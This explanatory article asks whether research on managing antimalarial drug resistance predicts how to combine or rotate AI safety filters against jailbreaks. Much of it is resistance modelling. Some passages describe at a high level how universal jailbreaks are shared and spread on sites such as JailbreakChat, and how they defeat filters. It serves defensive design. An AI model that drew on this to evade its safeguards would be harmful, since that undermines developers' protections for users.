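# Combining or rotating AI safety filters: what research on antimalarial drug resistance does and does not predict about jailbreaks

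## What do drug resistance and jailbreaks have in common?

Antimalarial drug resistance is the ability of malaria parasites to survive a drug that would normally kill them. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. In both cases, a defence becomes less effective as it is used, because the parasites or inputs it fails to stop are the ones that spread. Malaria researchers have worked for decades on how to use several drugs without making them all ineffective. Doctors can give the drugs together, give different drugs to different patients, or switch the whole population from one drug to the next. AI developers with several safeguards face a seemingly similar choice. Whether the malaria research can guide that choice depends on how similar the two problems are.

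### How a drug selects for resistant parasites

Malaria is an infection with single-celled *Plasmodium* parasites, which mosquitoes carry from person to person. It caused an estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, with most of the deaths among young African children, according to the World Health Organization's release *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). The research on resistance mostly concerns one species, *Plasmodium falciparum*.

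Drug resistance starts with random mutations in a few of the copies that parasites make as they multiply. Occasionally, a mutation makes a parasite less susceptible to a drug. The more parasites there are, the more likely this becomes, and an ordinary malaria case with symptoms involves between a hundred million and a trillion of them, according to *Artemisinin resistance and malaria elimination* (Hanboonkunupakarn, Tarning and colleagues, 2022).

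Whether the mutant spreads then depends on the drug. Every antimalarial has a minimal inhibitory concentration, the lowest level at which it stops the parasites growing, and this level is higher for resistant parasites. When the drug concentration in the blood is between the level for sensitive parasites and the level for resistant ones, the sensitive parasites die out and the resistant ones multiply, so the next mosquito to bite picks up mostly resistant parasites. Anything that lets some variants survive and spread more than others is called selection pressure. The drug exerts this pressure by removing the sensitive parasites that compete with the resistant ones, and it need not cause the mutation itself.

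How long a drug's concentration in the blood stays between those thresholds depends largely on its half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of the drug. Artemisinin, the most potent antimalarial, has a half-life of one to three hours and is undetectable within ten hours of a dose. Piperaquine, which doctors often pair with it, has a half-life of 20 to 30 days, so between a third and a half of it remains a month after treatment.

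### Why the standard treatment has two drugs

Artemisinin combination therapy (ACT) combines a fast-acting, short-lived artemisinin drug with a partner drug that stays in the body longer. In its August treatment guidelines, WHO (2025) recommends six such combinations for uncomplicated falciparum malaria.

Artemisinin and its partner drug have mismatched half-lives because artemisinin kills most of the parasites quickly and the partner drug clears the rest. Hanboonkunupakarn and colleagues report that artemisinin drugs cut the number of parasites a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold per 48-hour life cycle, while partner drugs cut it tenfold to a thousandfold. In an infection of ten billion parasites, the usual three-day course exposes them to artemisinin for about one full cycle, which at the lower rate leaves ten million. A partner drug that cuts the number a hundredfold per cycle then needs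 four more cycles, or about eight days, to bring it below one. (This ignores the immune system and whatever the partner drug killed in the first cycle.) Artemisinin leaves the body far too soon to clear these parasites, and short courses of it alone often let the infection return because some parasites go dormant while the drug is present. The partner drug therefore has to stay above its minimal inhibitory concentration well after the artemisinin has gone.

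The pairing also guards against resistance. The two drugs kill by different mechanisms, so a parasite with a mutation against one of them still dies from the other. This protection ends once the artemisinin has left the blood. The partner drug remains for weeks at a falling level, and parasites from a new mosquito bite are exposed to it alone. At first it stops them all. Later there is a period of days, called the window of selection, when it still stops sensitive parasites but no longer stops resistant ones. Hanboonkunupakarn and colleagues describe the ideal combination as two or more potent drugs with similar half-lives. An ACT falls well short of that because one drug is gone in hours, yet most practical experience with combinations against malaria comes from ACTs.

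Malaria parasites have adapted to both drugs in artemisinin-based combination therapies (ACTs). Health agencies call the resistance to artemisinin "partial" because, as WHO's *Molecular markers of antimalarial drug resistance* explains, only the parasite's early stages in the blood survive the drug better. The infection clears more slowly, but ACTs still cure patients as long as the partner drug works. In western Cambodia, the partner drug failed too. Cambodia made dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine its first-line treatment in 2008, and by 2010 doctors in the west were already seeing poor results. Africa is at an earlier stage of what may be the same process. WHO's 2025 release reports confirmed or suspected drug resistance in at least eight African countries, and allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Growing Malaria Drug Resistance Posing Threat to Frontline Treatment* (2026) reports that a nationwide survey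 found widespread resistance markers, including mutations linked to partial artemisinin resistance.

### Refusal training, filters and jailbreaks

A large language model first learns to predict text, which does not teach it to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training comes afterwards, and may involve giving the model examples of requests that violate its safety rules, paired with the right responses (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, 2025). When a jailbreak gets through, the standard remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly finds inputs that defeat the model and trains it on them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats this as the basic defence, but says that total robustness might not be possible.

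A safety classifier, or filter, is a separate model or detector that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. *SoK* (2026), a review that sorts defences by where they sit, calls those that screen a request before it reaches the model "pre-filters". Other filters check the model's answer. Two rates describe how well a filter works, the false negative rate (the share of attacks it misses) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless requests it blocks). Lowering one tends to raise the other, just as a higher dose of a drug can cure more patients but cause more side effects. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, compared detectors at a setting that blocks 1% of harmless requests. PromptGuard, an existing detector, missed 13.1% of jailbreaks, and the best of their own missed 0.2%.

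Filters are also quick to change. Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its refusal training often lags months behind the newest jailbreaks, whereas Piet and colleagues could retrain their detector every week. A national malaria programme typically needs 18 months to implement a new drug policy, according to WHO's *Multiple first-line therapies as part of the response to antimalarial drug resistance* (2024). A strategy that is logistically difficult with drugs might therefore be fairly easy with filters.

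Piet and colleagues divide a jailbreak into an exploit, the wording that gets past the safeguards, and a payload, the harmful request. In a universal jailbreak, the same exploit works for many payloads, so one person can write it and thousands can use it. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that new variants emerge almost daily. No safeguard has yet kept determined attackers out permanently, though some now delay them for much longer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported for the UK AI Security Institute that every leading model it tested had proved vulnerable, but that the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models.

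### Four ways to deploy several defences

The table gives the malaria strategies and their closest counterparts for filters.

| Strategy | In malaria treatment | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Combination | Every patient gets several drugs at once | Every request passes through several filters |
| Multiple first-line therapies (mixing) | Different patients get different drugs at the same time | Different requests meet different filters |
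| Rotation (cycling) | Everyone gets one drug for a time, then another | One filter covers all requests for a time, then another replaces it |
| Sequential use | Everyone gets one drug until it fails | One filter stays in place until attackers defeat it |

Malaria programmes have mostly used drugs sequentially. WHO advises countries to consider a new first-line treatment, the one patients get by default, when more than 10% of treatments fail. Countries in the Greater Mekong region of Southeast Asia changed drugs in this way as one ACT after another weakened, and WHO's 2024 guide notes that these changes were not part of a proactive plan. AI developers tend to do something similar. Williams-King and colleagues describe a cycle in which attackers find a new method, defenders patch it, and attackers move on to another.

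Boni, White and Baird (2016), in *The Community As the Patient in Malaria-Endemic Areas*, make the case for multiple first-line therapies. A parasite that has become resistant to lumefantrine, one of the partner drugs, gains nothing from it if the next person it infects takes dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine. With three ACTs in equal use, the mutation helps in only one infection out of three. Clinics could get this effect by stocking different drugs, or by prescribing according to the day of the week. (WHO's guide uses the term more widely and counts rotation as one form of it. Here it always means different drugs for different patients at the same time.)

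Something close to this exists for language models. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a "moving target defense" from 2023 that answers each request with a model picked at random from several. It cut the success rate of attacks from 37.5% to zero. However, it varies whole models, whereas the malaria analogy would vary filters, and the success rate doesn't show how long the defence would last once attackers had got used to it.

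The strategies can also be nested. Multiple first-line therapies usually means using several ACTs, each already a combination, and a developer could similarly rotate whole stacks of filters. Even a single filter in front of a model with refusal training is a kind of combination.

### What the comparison assumes

In this comparison, an attack corresponds to a parasite, a filter to a drug, and the copying of a working attack to transmission between patients. There is some evidence that people do copy working attacks. Piet and colleagues took some of their data from JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, where people uploaded universal jailbreaks and voted on which ones worked, and the most popular were listed at the top. They use the term "diffusion" for the process in which someone discovers a jailbreak and others then adopt it at scale. This is fairly similar to an epidemic,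 although votes are only an indirect measure of use, and the similarity is weaker for single-purpose jailbreaks, which hardly anyone else has a reason to copy.

The rest of the comparison is less certain. Saying that a filter selects among attacks assumes that the filter causes the mix of attacks to change. The JailbreakChat data cannot establish this, because Piet and colleagues assume that attackers are unaware of their detector. The comparison also assumes that blocking an attack takes it out of circulation, as killing a parasite stops it from reproducing, but an attacker still has the blocked prompt on file.

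Resistance theory relies heavily on fitness cost, the disadvantage a resistant variant has against a sensitive one when the drug is absent. An attack that gets past a filter might have a similar disadvantage, such as being longer or drawing worse answers from the model, but it may not. The theory also relies on mutations arising by chance and separately for each drug. People who write jailbreaks search deliberately, and a single trick may beat two filters at once, the equivalent of cross-resistance in malaria.

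Two other concepts, the refuge and the window of selection, apply loosely to jailbreaks. A refuge is the part of a parasite population not exposed to the drug, where sensitive parasites survive and keep competing with resistant ones. Models without filters resemble a refuge, but it is unclear whether simple attacks on those models compete with anything. The window of selection is the period when the drug level in the body has fallen enough for resistant parasites to survive but still kills sensitive ones. A filter doesn't weaken this way, because it works at full strength until someone switches it off. The closest equivalent is probably an outdated filter that still stops old attacks but lets newer ones through.

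No published study appears to have applied resistance-management theory to jailbreaks, though several draw on related ideas. AI Impacts' *Alexander Fleming antibiotic resistance and relevant lessons for the mitigation of risk* (2023) treats antibiotic resistance as a precedent for AI risk in general and does not discuss filters. Williams-King and colleagues draw lessons from cybersecurity. *Position* argues for AI safety through "coevolution", using the immune system as its model. Engineers have also used evolution as a method. *DARWIN* (2026) breeds new attack strategies by crossover and mutation to test and improve a guardrail, and *Peer Pressure* (2026) evolves populations of attackers and defenders against each other. Both are ways to build a better filter, whereas the question raised by malaria research is how to deploy several filters so that they last.

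### Three predictions that could fail

The malaria theory yields at least three predictions about filters. Even for malaria, these predictions rest more on models and inference than on trials. Boni and colleagues point out that nobody has formally measured how much drug combinations delay resistance in the real world, because such a trial would be unmanageably large and long.

1. Combination outlasts rotation. Two filters that work together should hold out for longer than the same two in turn, because an attack has to get past both at once. The prediction fails if attackers commonly find one change that beats both filters, or can work on them one at a time.

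2. Rotation works only where resistance is costly. Malawi gave up chloroquine in 1993, when it was failing. The genetic marker of resistance then declined until, by 2001, it was undetectable, and in a trial in 2005 the drug again cured almost every child. Resistant parasites had apparently been at a disadvantage once the drug was gone. A filter that returns after a rest should likewise stop the attacks that used to beat it only if those attacks have meanwhile fallen out of use. The prediction is wrong if rotation slows attackers even though their old attacks have lost nothing, for instance because they waste time working out which filter is in place.

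3. Weak doses speed resistance. In his Nobel lecture of 1945 Alexander Fleming, the discoverer of penicillin, warned that people who took too little of it would make their microbes resistant. By analogy, a filter that stops only the feeblest attacks should breed stronger ones sooner than a strict filter would. "Weak" here refers to the dose and not to the number of people treated: a drug that few people take leaves a large refuge, and WHO wants more diagnostic testing partly so that patients whose fever has another cause do not get antimalarials. The prediction fails if attackers who meet a weak filter simply keep using the easy attack that already works.

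## Why can two drugs given together outlast the same drugs used in turn?

The usual argument for combining drugs is that the chances of resistance to each one multiply. *From knowledge to action* (2026), a review of herbicide resistance, gives the example of a plant with a one in 100,000 chance of a resistance mutation to each of two herbicides. If the mutations are independent, the chance of both in one plant is one in ten billion. Doctors combine drugs against tuberculosis and HIV for much the same reason. New mutations keep arising among the huge number of microbes inside each patient, so a single drug almost inevitably fails.

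Levick, South and Hastings (2017), in *A Two-Locus Model of the Evolution of Insecticide Resistance*, point out that malaria is somewhat different. Mutations against most malaria drugs arise rarely and then spread from person to person, and the multiplication doesn't account for spread. A parasite with only one of the two mutations can still become more common under both drugs, because the other drug won't kill every parasite it reaches. Giving the drugs together also promotes resistance to both at once, whereas a country that uses them in turn saves the second until the first has failed. A combination lasts longer only if the drugs protect each other enough to make up for this.

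Madgwick and Kanitz (2022), in *Beyond redundant kill*, work out when a combination outlasts sequential use, with about the simplest model that can answer the question. They built it for insecticides, but the algebra would be the same for any two agents and any population that evolves resistance to them. Insecticide researchers call a combination a "mixture", which is different from mixing, where different patients get different drugs. Madgwick and Kanitz treat rotation as equivalent to sequential use because both use only one agent at a time.

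### The model

Exposure, x, is the share of insects that come into contact with an agent. Effectiveness, m, is the share of sensitive insects that die on contact, and is the same for both agents. Fitness, ω, is the share of a given type that survives each generation. A single mutation makes an insect fully resistant to one agent. The mutation does not reduce fitness and gives no protection against the other agent.

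A single agent kills a share xm of the sensitive insects, so their fitness is 1 − xm. All the resistant insects survive, so their fitness is 1. The ratio of resistant to sensitive insects therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − xm) every generation.

Madgwick and Kanitz start with one resistant insect in a billion and count an agent as having failed when half the insects resist it. The ratio of resistant to sensitive insects has to grow from 1 in 10⁹ − 1 to 1 in 1. Writing L for ln(10⁹ − 1), which is about 20.7, this takes L / ln(1/(1 − xm)) generations. Two agents used one after the other last twice as long:

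T(sequential) = 2L / ln(1/(1 − xm))

In a combination, a sensitive insect that meets the agents has to survive both, which it does with probability (1 − m)². Sensitive fitness is then 1 − x(1 − (1 − m)²). An insect that resists one agent still has to survive the other, so its fitness is 1 − xm. (Insects that resist both are so rare at this stage that the model ignores them.) Resistance to the two agents spreads side by side and at the same speed, so nothing is doubled:

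T(combination) = L / ln((1 − xm) / (1 − x(1 − (1 − m)²)))

The table gives results for four cases. The two middle columns show the resistant insects' advantage, which is the factor by which they outgrow sensitive ones each generation.

| Exposure x | Effectiveness m | Advantage with one agent | Advantage in combination | Generations, sequential | Generations, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
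| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.82 | 1.09 | 69 | 243 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 144 | 114 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 6.90 | 2.44 | 21 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 18 | 9 |

For the top row, suppose we start with 1,000 sensitive insects and 1,000 resistant ones. With one agent in use, 500 of the sensitive insects never encounter it and 50 of the rest survive it, so 550 survive, compared with all 1,000 resistant insects. With both agents in use, 505 sensitive insects survive, compared with 550 resistant ones, because the second agent kills most of the resistant insects that encounter it. Adding the second agent therefore reduces the mutation's survival advantage from about 82% to about 9%.

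The second row shows that a combination can fail to outlast sequential use even when the agents protect each other. Each agent lasts 72 generations alone and 114 in the combination, but using one after the other would last 144. South and Hastings (2018), in *Insecticide resistance evolution with mixtures and sequences*, give a similar example from a fuller genetic model, where each insecticide lasts 60 generations alone and both last 90 together. Levick and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with varying inputs and found that every insecticide lasted longer in a combination than alone, but sequential use still lasted longer than the combination in 56% of the runs where resistance took hold within 500 generations.

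The generations in the table are for ranking strategies, not forecasting. Levick and colleagues warn against converting such figures into years, because the time to resistance depends heavily on how common resistance is at the start, which generally can't be known.

### Why the agents have to be effective

A mutation against one agent helps an insect only if the other agent fails to kill it. If the agents never fail (m = 1), singly resistant and sensitive insects have the same fitness in the formula, so resistance never spreads.

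This special case shaped the early debate. Levick and colleagues describe a much-cited 1985 model by Mani in which combinations always delayed resistance, "often by many orders of magnitude". Mani assumed that the insecticides killed every sensitive insect they touched and that a tenth of the insects escaped contact. The benefit shrinks quickly if the insecticides kill fewer of the sensitive insects they touch. With half the insects exposed, a combination lasts about 2,100 generations if each insecticide kills 99% on contact, and 243 if each kills 90%. Another modeller, Roush, concluded in 1998 that insecticides in the field rarely kill sensitive insects consistently enough for combinations to work, because coverage is incomplete and residues decay.

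Madgwick and Kanitz think this scepticism went too far, and the formula partly supports them. At 50% exposure, a combination lasts as long as sequential use when each agent is about 62% effective, which is demanding but far from perfect. Below that, the combination fails sooner. Its lifetime is shortest when each agent kills around 59% of the sensitive insects, and gets longer again for very weak agents because they exert hardly any selection pressure.

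Resistance therefore evolves faster against a more effective agent used alone, but in a combination that agent also protects its partner better. When South and Hastings raised the effectiveness of one insecticide from 0.5 to 0.8 and left the other unchanged, sequential use lasted 90 generations instead of 120, and the combination lasted 115 instead of 90. The combination gained time because resistance to the weaker insecticide rose slowly at first, speeding up only once about half the insects could survive the stronger one.

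### Why there has to be a refuge

The last row of the table has the same effective agents as the first, but the combination lasts only half as long as sequential use. The only difference is that every insect now meets the agents, so there is no refuge. The second agent kills nine tenths of the sensitive insects that survived the first, and nine tenths of the resistant ones. Resistant insects therefore keep the tenfold advantage they would have without the second agent. The combination kills far more insects but does not slow resistance to either agent.

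A refuge changes this because the insects in it survive whether or not they are resistant. In the top row, 500 of the 505 sensitive survivors and 500 of the 550 resistant ones were never exposed to the agents. Resistance helps only the exposed insects, and the second agent kills nearly all of those that would have survived the first. With agents that are 90% effective, the combination lasts longer even with a small refuge, as long as no more than about 96% of the insects are exposed.

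This also explains why using two agents at the same time isn't enough. The protection depends on the same insects meeting both agents and the same insects escaping both. If each agent independently reaches half the insects, a quarter meet both, a quarter meet neither and half meet only one. Madgwick and Kanitz show that each resistance then spreads exactly as fast as if its agent were used alone. Both agents wear out at once, so they last half as long as they would in sequence.

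In farming, a refuge is an area of ordinary crops near crops that carry a gene for the insect-killing toxin *Bt*. Insects sensitive to the toxin can survive and breed there. *Clinically immune hosts as a refuge for drug-sensitive malaria parasites* (2008) describes a natural equivalent in people. Where malaria is common, many become immune enough to carry parasites without feeling ill. They take fewer antimalarials but can still infect mosquitoes, though less efficiently than other patients. In the study's simulations, more transmission meant more immune carriers, a larger refuge, and slower spread of resistance. The study suggests this may be why resistance is more likely to emerge where transmission is low or unstable. *The influence of biological, epidemiological, and treatment factors* (2022), another modelling study, also finds that resistance evolves more readily in low-transmission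 settings, and attributes this to lower immunity and less competition between parasites inside each host.

A refuge also slows resistance to a single drug, since it lowers x in both formulas. Without a refuge, though, the partner drug in a combination gives no protection unless it kills every sensitive parasite. The drawback of a refuge is that the parasites in it go untreated, and nobody would withhold drugs from sick people to preserve one. A developer who passes every request through two filters has set x to 1, the case where combining does worse than rotating, unless models without those filters count as a refuge.

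### Redundant kill and additional kill

Most explanations of why combinations work rely on redundant kill, in which an insect that resists one agent is killed by the other. Madgwick and Kanitz measure it as the mortality of insects resistant to one agent divided by the mortality of sensitive insects. In their model this ratio is 1/(2 − m), where m is the effectiveness of each agent, so it is 91% when effectiveness is 0.9 and 67% when it is 0.5. Sequential use has no redundant kill, because an insect that resists the current agent isn't exposed to a second one at the same time.

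Redundant kill can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't depend on exposure, so it is 91% in both the first and last rows of the table, yet the combination does badly in the last row. Madgwick and Kanitz also describe "additional kill", the sensitive insects that the first agent misses and the second kills. As a share of what one agent kills alone, it is 1 − m, which is 10% for the more effective agents and 50% for the weaker ones. (Their printed expression, xm(1 − m)/(1 − xm), divides the same extra deaths by the number of insects that survive a single agent.) Additional kill always speeds up resistance, because it removes more of the resistant insects' competitors.

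So killing more insects lowers a combination's score on time to resistance, even though killing insects is the purpose of spraying. Madgwick and Kanitz therefore think that this usual measure undervalues combinations. They propose "control time", which multiplies the share of sensitive insects killed each generation by the number of generations before resistance. In the second row of the table, sequential use kills 25% of sensitive insects per generation for 144 generations, which gives a control time of 36. The combination kills 37.5% for 114 generations, which gives a higher control time of 43. They find that combinations score higher on this measure at any effectiveness if exposure is at most 50%. In the last row, the combination still scores lower, with 9 against 16.

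Holding the overall kill equal also makes the comparison fair. In the second row, this means weakening each agent in the combination from 50% effectiveness to about 29%, so that together they kill 25% of the population, as one agent did at full strength. The combination then lasts 160 generations, against 144 for sequential use. Another option is to keep the agents at full strength and expose fewer insects. With 90% effective agents and full exposure, sequential use kills 90% of sensitive insects and lasts 18 generations. A combination that reaches only 91% of the insects also kills 90% of sensitive insects, but lasts 35 generations.

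Finally, Madgwick and Kanitz compare the strategies with each at its own best exposure. They calculate how many insects each strategy can kill while delaying resistance for at least 100 generations, perhaps the time it takes to develop a new product. Sequential use can kill about 34% of sensitive insects per generation, however effective the agents are. A combination can kill 41% if the agents' effectiveness is 0.5 and 72% if it is 0.9. On this basis they conclude that combinations are better in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

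Both of them work for Syngenta, a pesticide maker that could profit from selling mixtures. This matters less for the algebra, which anyone can check, than for the choice of measure, because every alternative they propose favors combinations more than the standard one does. Their best case also assumes that users can set exposure at any level and that a second agent costs nothing. They acknowledge the cost and say that counting it could make sequential use the better choice. Levick and colleagues and South and Hastings, most of whom were at the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine, agree that effectiveness and exposure drive the result, with combinations doing well when effectiveness is high and exposure is low.

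### What if resistance is already common?

The worked cases start with one resistant insect in a billion. Changing this starting frequency affects how long both strategies last but not which lasts longer, because it enters both formulas only through L. If one insect in a hundred is resistant to each agent at the start, the first row gives 15 generations for sequential use and 54 for the combination, the same ratio as before. South and Hastings also found that starting frequencies made little difference to which strategy did better.

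Combining works less well when one agent is already failing, because an agent that no longer kills can't protect its partner. The formula doesn't cover this case. Levick and colleagues simulated it with field and laboratory data on two old insecticides, DDT and HCH, with resistance to HCH starting at one in a thousand. Used alone, HCH lasted 150 generations. Combined with DDT, it lasted 550 if DDT resistance genes started at a frequency of 10%, and 480 if they started at 50%. A compromised partner was therefore still much better than none, although DDT in this example still killed some of the resistant insects. *Pre-existing partner-drug resistance to artemisinin combination therapies* (Watson, Gao and colleagues, 2022) also finds, using malaria models, that artemisinin resistance emerges and spreads more easily where parasites already resist the partner drug.

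The model also assumes that any organism exposed to one agent is exposed to the other. Every course of an ACT violates this assumption, because the partner drug stays in the body long after the artemisinin is gone.

### What if one variant can survive both?

The most important assumption is that no single variant gets past both agents. With cross-resistance, one mutation defeats both, so there is no redundant kill. In the most favourable case for the combination (x = 0.5 and m = 0.9), a cross-resistant mutation starting at one in a billion shortens the combination's life from 243 generations to 30. It shortens sequential use from 69 generations to 35, because the second agent is already useless by the time it is used. The combination now fails slightly sooner than sequential use because it selects for the cross-resistant insects a little more strongly.

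Making the mutation rarer at the start doesn't help much. If it begins at one in a trillion, a thousand times rarer, the combination still lasts only about 40 generations. The same is true of a variant with two separate mutations, as long as it passes them on together. Sexual reproduction can separate them, which is one reason combinations may work better against mosquitoes than against something that copies itself. A combination is protected by the absence of doubly resistant variants, which requires a small enough population or rare enough mutations.

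Angst, Tepekule and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing treatment strategies to reduce antibiotic resistance*, tested this with bacteria. They used a robot to simulate hospitals on plastic plates, with each of 94 wells representing a patient. Some wells held *E. coli*. Every day the robot transferred bacteria to fresh wells with antibiotics, replaced some patients with new arrivals, and spread infections between wells. The drugs were streptomycin and nalidixic acid, which work in different ways. When no arrivals carried resistant bacteria, combining the drugs cleared every infection. The combination also beat the other strategies when some arrivals carried bacteria resistant to one drug. When some arrivals carried bacteria resistant to both, the combination was no longer significantly better than cycling between the drugs or assigning them at random, and double resistance reached high levels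 under every strategy.

They also checked whether the combination worked better only because it used more drug. In the main experiment, each antibiotic was at twice the lowest concentration that stops sensitive bacteria growing. The combination still prevented double resistance when they halved both doses, so the total amount of drug was probably not the reason. The strain they used mutates about a hundred times faster than normal, which makes the result more impressive, though each population was small. Bacteria can also acquire resistance by passing genes to one another. Muetter, Angst and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of treatment strategies on the epidemiological dynamics*, found that combining drugs was still the best strategy for preventing new double resistance, partly because it left fewer patients carrying two strains, each resistant to a different drug, that could exchange genes.

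A tumour can contain enough cells for some to resist two drugs before treatment starts. In *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013) calculated how many such cells to expect, assuming that 50 different mutations can defeat each drug. If no mutation defeats both drugs, a cell needs two separate mutations, so the expected number of doubly resistant cells depends on the square of the mutation rate. For a tumour of a billion cells, their formula gives about 0.16. If even one possible mutation defeats both drugs, the number depends on the mutation rate itself, and the formula gives about 250 for a tumour of the same size.

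They then applied the model to the tumours of 22 real patients. Without cross-resistance, two drugs together had a better than 95% chance of eradicating all the tumours in eight of the patients, and at least a 70% chance in the rest. If just one possible mutation could cause resistance to both drugs, the chance of failure was 68% for the patient with the least cancer and close to 100% for most of the others. The number of mutations that could defeat each drug separately made almost no difference.

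Cross-resistance is often partial, and in that case a well-timed sequence of drugs can work better than a combination. Dabi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*, simulated tumours under two drugs, where some mutations gave weaker protection against both. They compared a combination with a sequence in which the doctor switches drugs at the best possible moment, usually when the tumour is near its smallest, rather than waiting for the first drug to fail. Without cross-resistance, the combination did better even at about half the dose of each drug. When a cross-resistant mutation gave half the protection of a mutation specific to one drug, and the total dose was the same, the combination eradicated the tumour in 10% of runs and the sequence in 63%.

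The sequence worked better because cells with full resistance to the first drug outcompeted cells with partial resistance to both. By the time the doctor switched drugs, few partly resistant cells were left, and the second drug could kill the others. Under the combination, the partly resistant cells were the best adapted throughout. The sequence's advantage shrinks as cross-resistance approaches full strength, when both strategies mostly fail.

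Combinations could also make cross-resistance more common, by removing the variants that would otherwise have outcompeted the cross-resistant ones. The reasoning above leaves this out because it treats cross-resistance as either possible or not. Levick and colleagues quote an earlier warning that combinations would create "intense selection for cross resistance". Comont, Lowe and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of generalist resistance to herbicide mixtures reveals a trade-off*, looked for signs of this in blackgrass, a weed of wheat fields. They collected seed from 132 fields on 71 English farms, tested the plants against three herbicides, and compared the results with each field's history of spraying. Fields with more use of herbicide mixtures had fewer plants with mutations against a specific herbicide. But plants from those fields had higher levels of a protein linked to a general ability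 to break down herbicides, which can protect a plant against several at once.

The two effects seem to have cancelled out. Fields with more use of mixtures had less resistance to the one herbicide that the general mechanism didn't protect weeds against, and neither more nor less resistance to the other two. The study is observational, so it can't show that mixtures caused the difference, and farmers with the worst weeds may have sprayed differently. But experiments with other organisms had similar results. In *Are Efficient-Dose Mixtures a Solution to Reduce Fungicide Load* (2021), a fungus that evolved under mixtures often resisted a broader range of fungicides, though less strongly, than one that evolved under a single fungicide.

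Partial cross-resistance does not necessarily rule out a combination. *Multi-omics insights into mosquito insecticide resistance for integrated vector management* (2026), a review, cites models in which full-dose insecticide mixtures outlast sequences and rotations despite it. But the review warns that combining two compounds broken down by the same enzymes may speed up resistance to both, so the choice of partner is crucial. Chemical labels are only a rough guide to that choice. *Modelling Resistance Management Benefits of Incomplete Cross‐Resistance* (2026) examines epoxiconazole and prochloraz, two fungicides that attack the same target. Even so, in a fungal population sampled in England in 2015, some of the variants most resistant to one were among the easiest to kill with the other.

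## Which way of using several antimalarials delays resistance longest?

In computer simulations of malaria, triple ACTs, which have two partner drugs instead of one, delay resistance longer than any way of distributing the existing ACTs. Among those ways, giving different patients different ACTs (mixing) usually does better than cycling, though often not by much, and in some conditions it does worse.

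Nobody has confirmed this ranking in a real population, and probably nobody will. In *Optimum population-level use of artemisinin combination therapies*, Nguyen, Olliaro and colleagues (2015) write that such strategies "will never be testable in the field". They argue that models might therefore be the only evidence health ministries can get, so the modellers' assumptions matter a lot.

### Mixing against cycling

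Malaria modellers generally simulate people one by one. Nguyen and colleagues followed a million simulated people for 20 years, tracking each person's immunity, parasites and drug levels as mosquitoes spread the infection. Three ACTs were available: artemether-lumefantrine, artesunate-amodiaquine and dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine. (The partner drug comes second in each name, so "the lumefantrine ACT" below means the first of these.)

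Under mixing, each ACT went to a third of patients. Under cycling, everyone switched to the next ACT every five years. Under sequential use, everyone switched a year after the failure rate reached 10%, which imitates current practice, including the delay in switching. The researchers repeated the comparison with different levels of transmission, treatment coverage, drug half-life and fitness cost.

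Mixing had the fewest treatment failures in 4,434 of 5,146 simulations, or 86.2%. That count excludes simulations in which malaria died out, which happened most often under mixing. The gain was modest, with a median of 10.6% fewer failures than five-year cycling and 9.6% fewer than sequential use.

The gain looks small partly because the study counts patients who get no treatment as failures. If 60 out of 100 patients get an ACT and it fails in six of them, the study counts 46 failures, including 40 untreated patients whom no choice of drug can help. Preventing all six drug failures would lower the count by only 13%.

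Mixing can expose parasites to a different partner drug in each new patient. Cycling would match this only if the drugs changed about as often as the parasite passes from person to person, which is roughly five times a year. If each partner drug is used for five years, parasites have about 25 generations to adapt to it.

All three ACTs contain an artemisinin drug, however, so both mixing and cycling keep exposing parasites to artemisinin. When Nguyen and colleagues simulated a mix in which a hypothetical drug combination without artemisinin replaced one of the ACTs, artemisinin resistance took 43% to 72% longer to reach 1% of parasites. Even with three ACTs, mixing protected artemisinin indirectly. In nearly all comparisons, it led to 28% to 78% fewer cases in which a patient's parasites already resisted the partner drug and artemisinin was in effect working alone.

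### Triple ACTs

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of recombination on multi-drug resistance evolution in Plasmodium falciparum malaria*, used a more detailed version of the same model. It covers 25 places in the parasite's genome that affect resistance, but they allowed only ten types of mutation in the published runs. They simulated 100,000 people for 15 years, with three quarters of patients treated, and compared triple ACTs with mixing and several kinds of cycling.

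The triple ACTs led to 48% to 97% fewer treatment failures than the other strategies. Artemisinin resistance took 1.7 to 3.4 times as long to reach 1% of parasites as it did under the best of the others. The drop in treatment failures partly reflects better treatment, since a third drug can cure a patient whose parasites survive the other two. The time resistance takes to reach 1% more directly measures how much the extra drug slows evolution.

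One of the two triple ACTs, artemether-lumefantrine-amodiaquine, has a further advantage. At one position in a parasite gene called *pfcrt*, one variant helps the parasite survive amodiaquine and the other helps it survive lumefantrine. A parasite can't have both variants, and Tran and colleagues know of no genotype that resists both drugs. Adapting to one drug makes the parasite more vulnerable to the other, which is the opposite of cross-resistance.

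In *Preventing antimalarial drug resistance with triple artemisinin-based combination therapies*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared triple ACTs with continued use of an ordinary ACT. They used two independently built models, one from Penn State University and one from the Mahidol Oxford Tropical Medicine Research Unit, and did not simulate mixing. After ten years, the triple ACTs had lower failure rates in 52 of 54 scenarios. In the other two, malaria had almost disappeared under either treatment.

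The models' results differed much more on speed. In the main scenario, a country had already used the piperaquine ACT for 15 years. If it continued for another ten, the main artemisinin resistance mutation reached 88% of parasites in the Penn State model and 57% in the other. If it switched to the lumefantrine-amodiaquine triple ACT instead, the mutation reached 1.5% and 16%, respectively. It therefore seems fairly certain that switching slows the mutation's spread, but not by how much.

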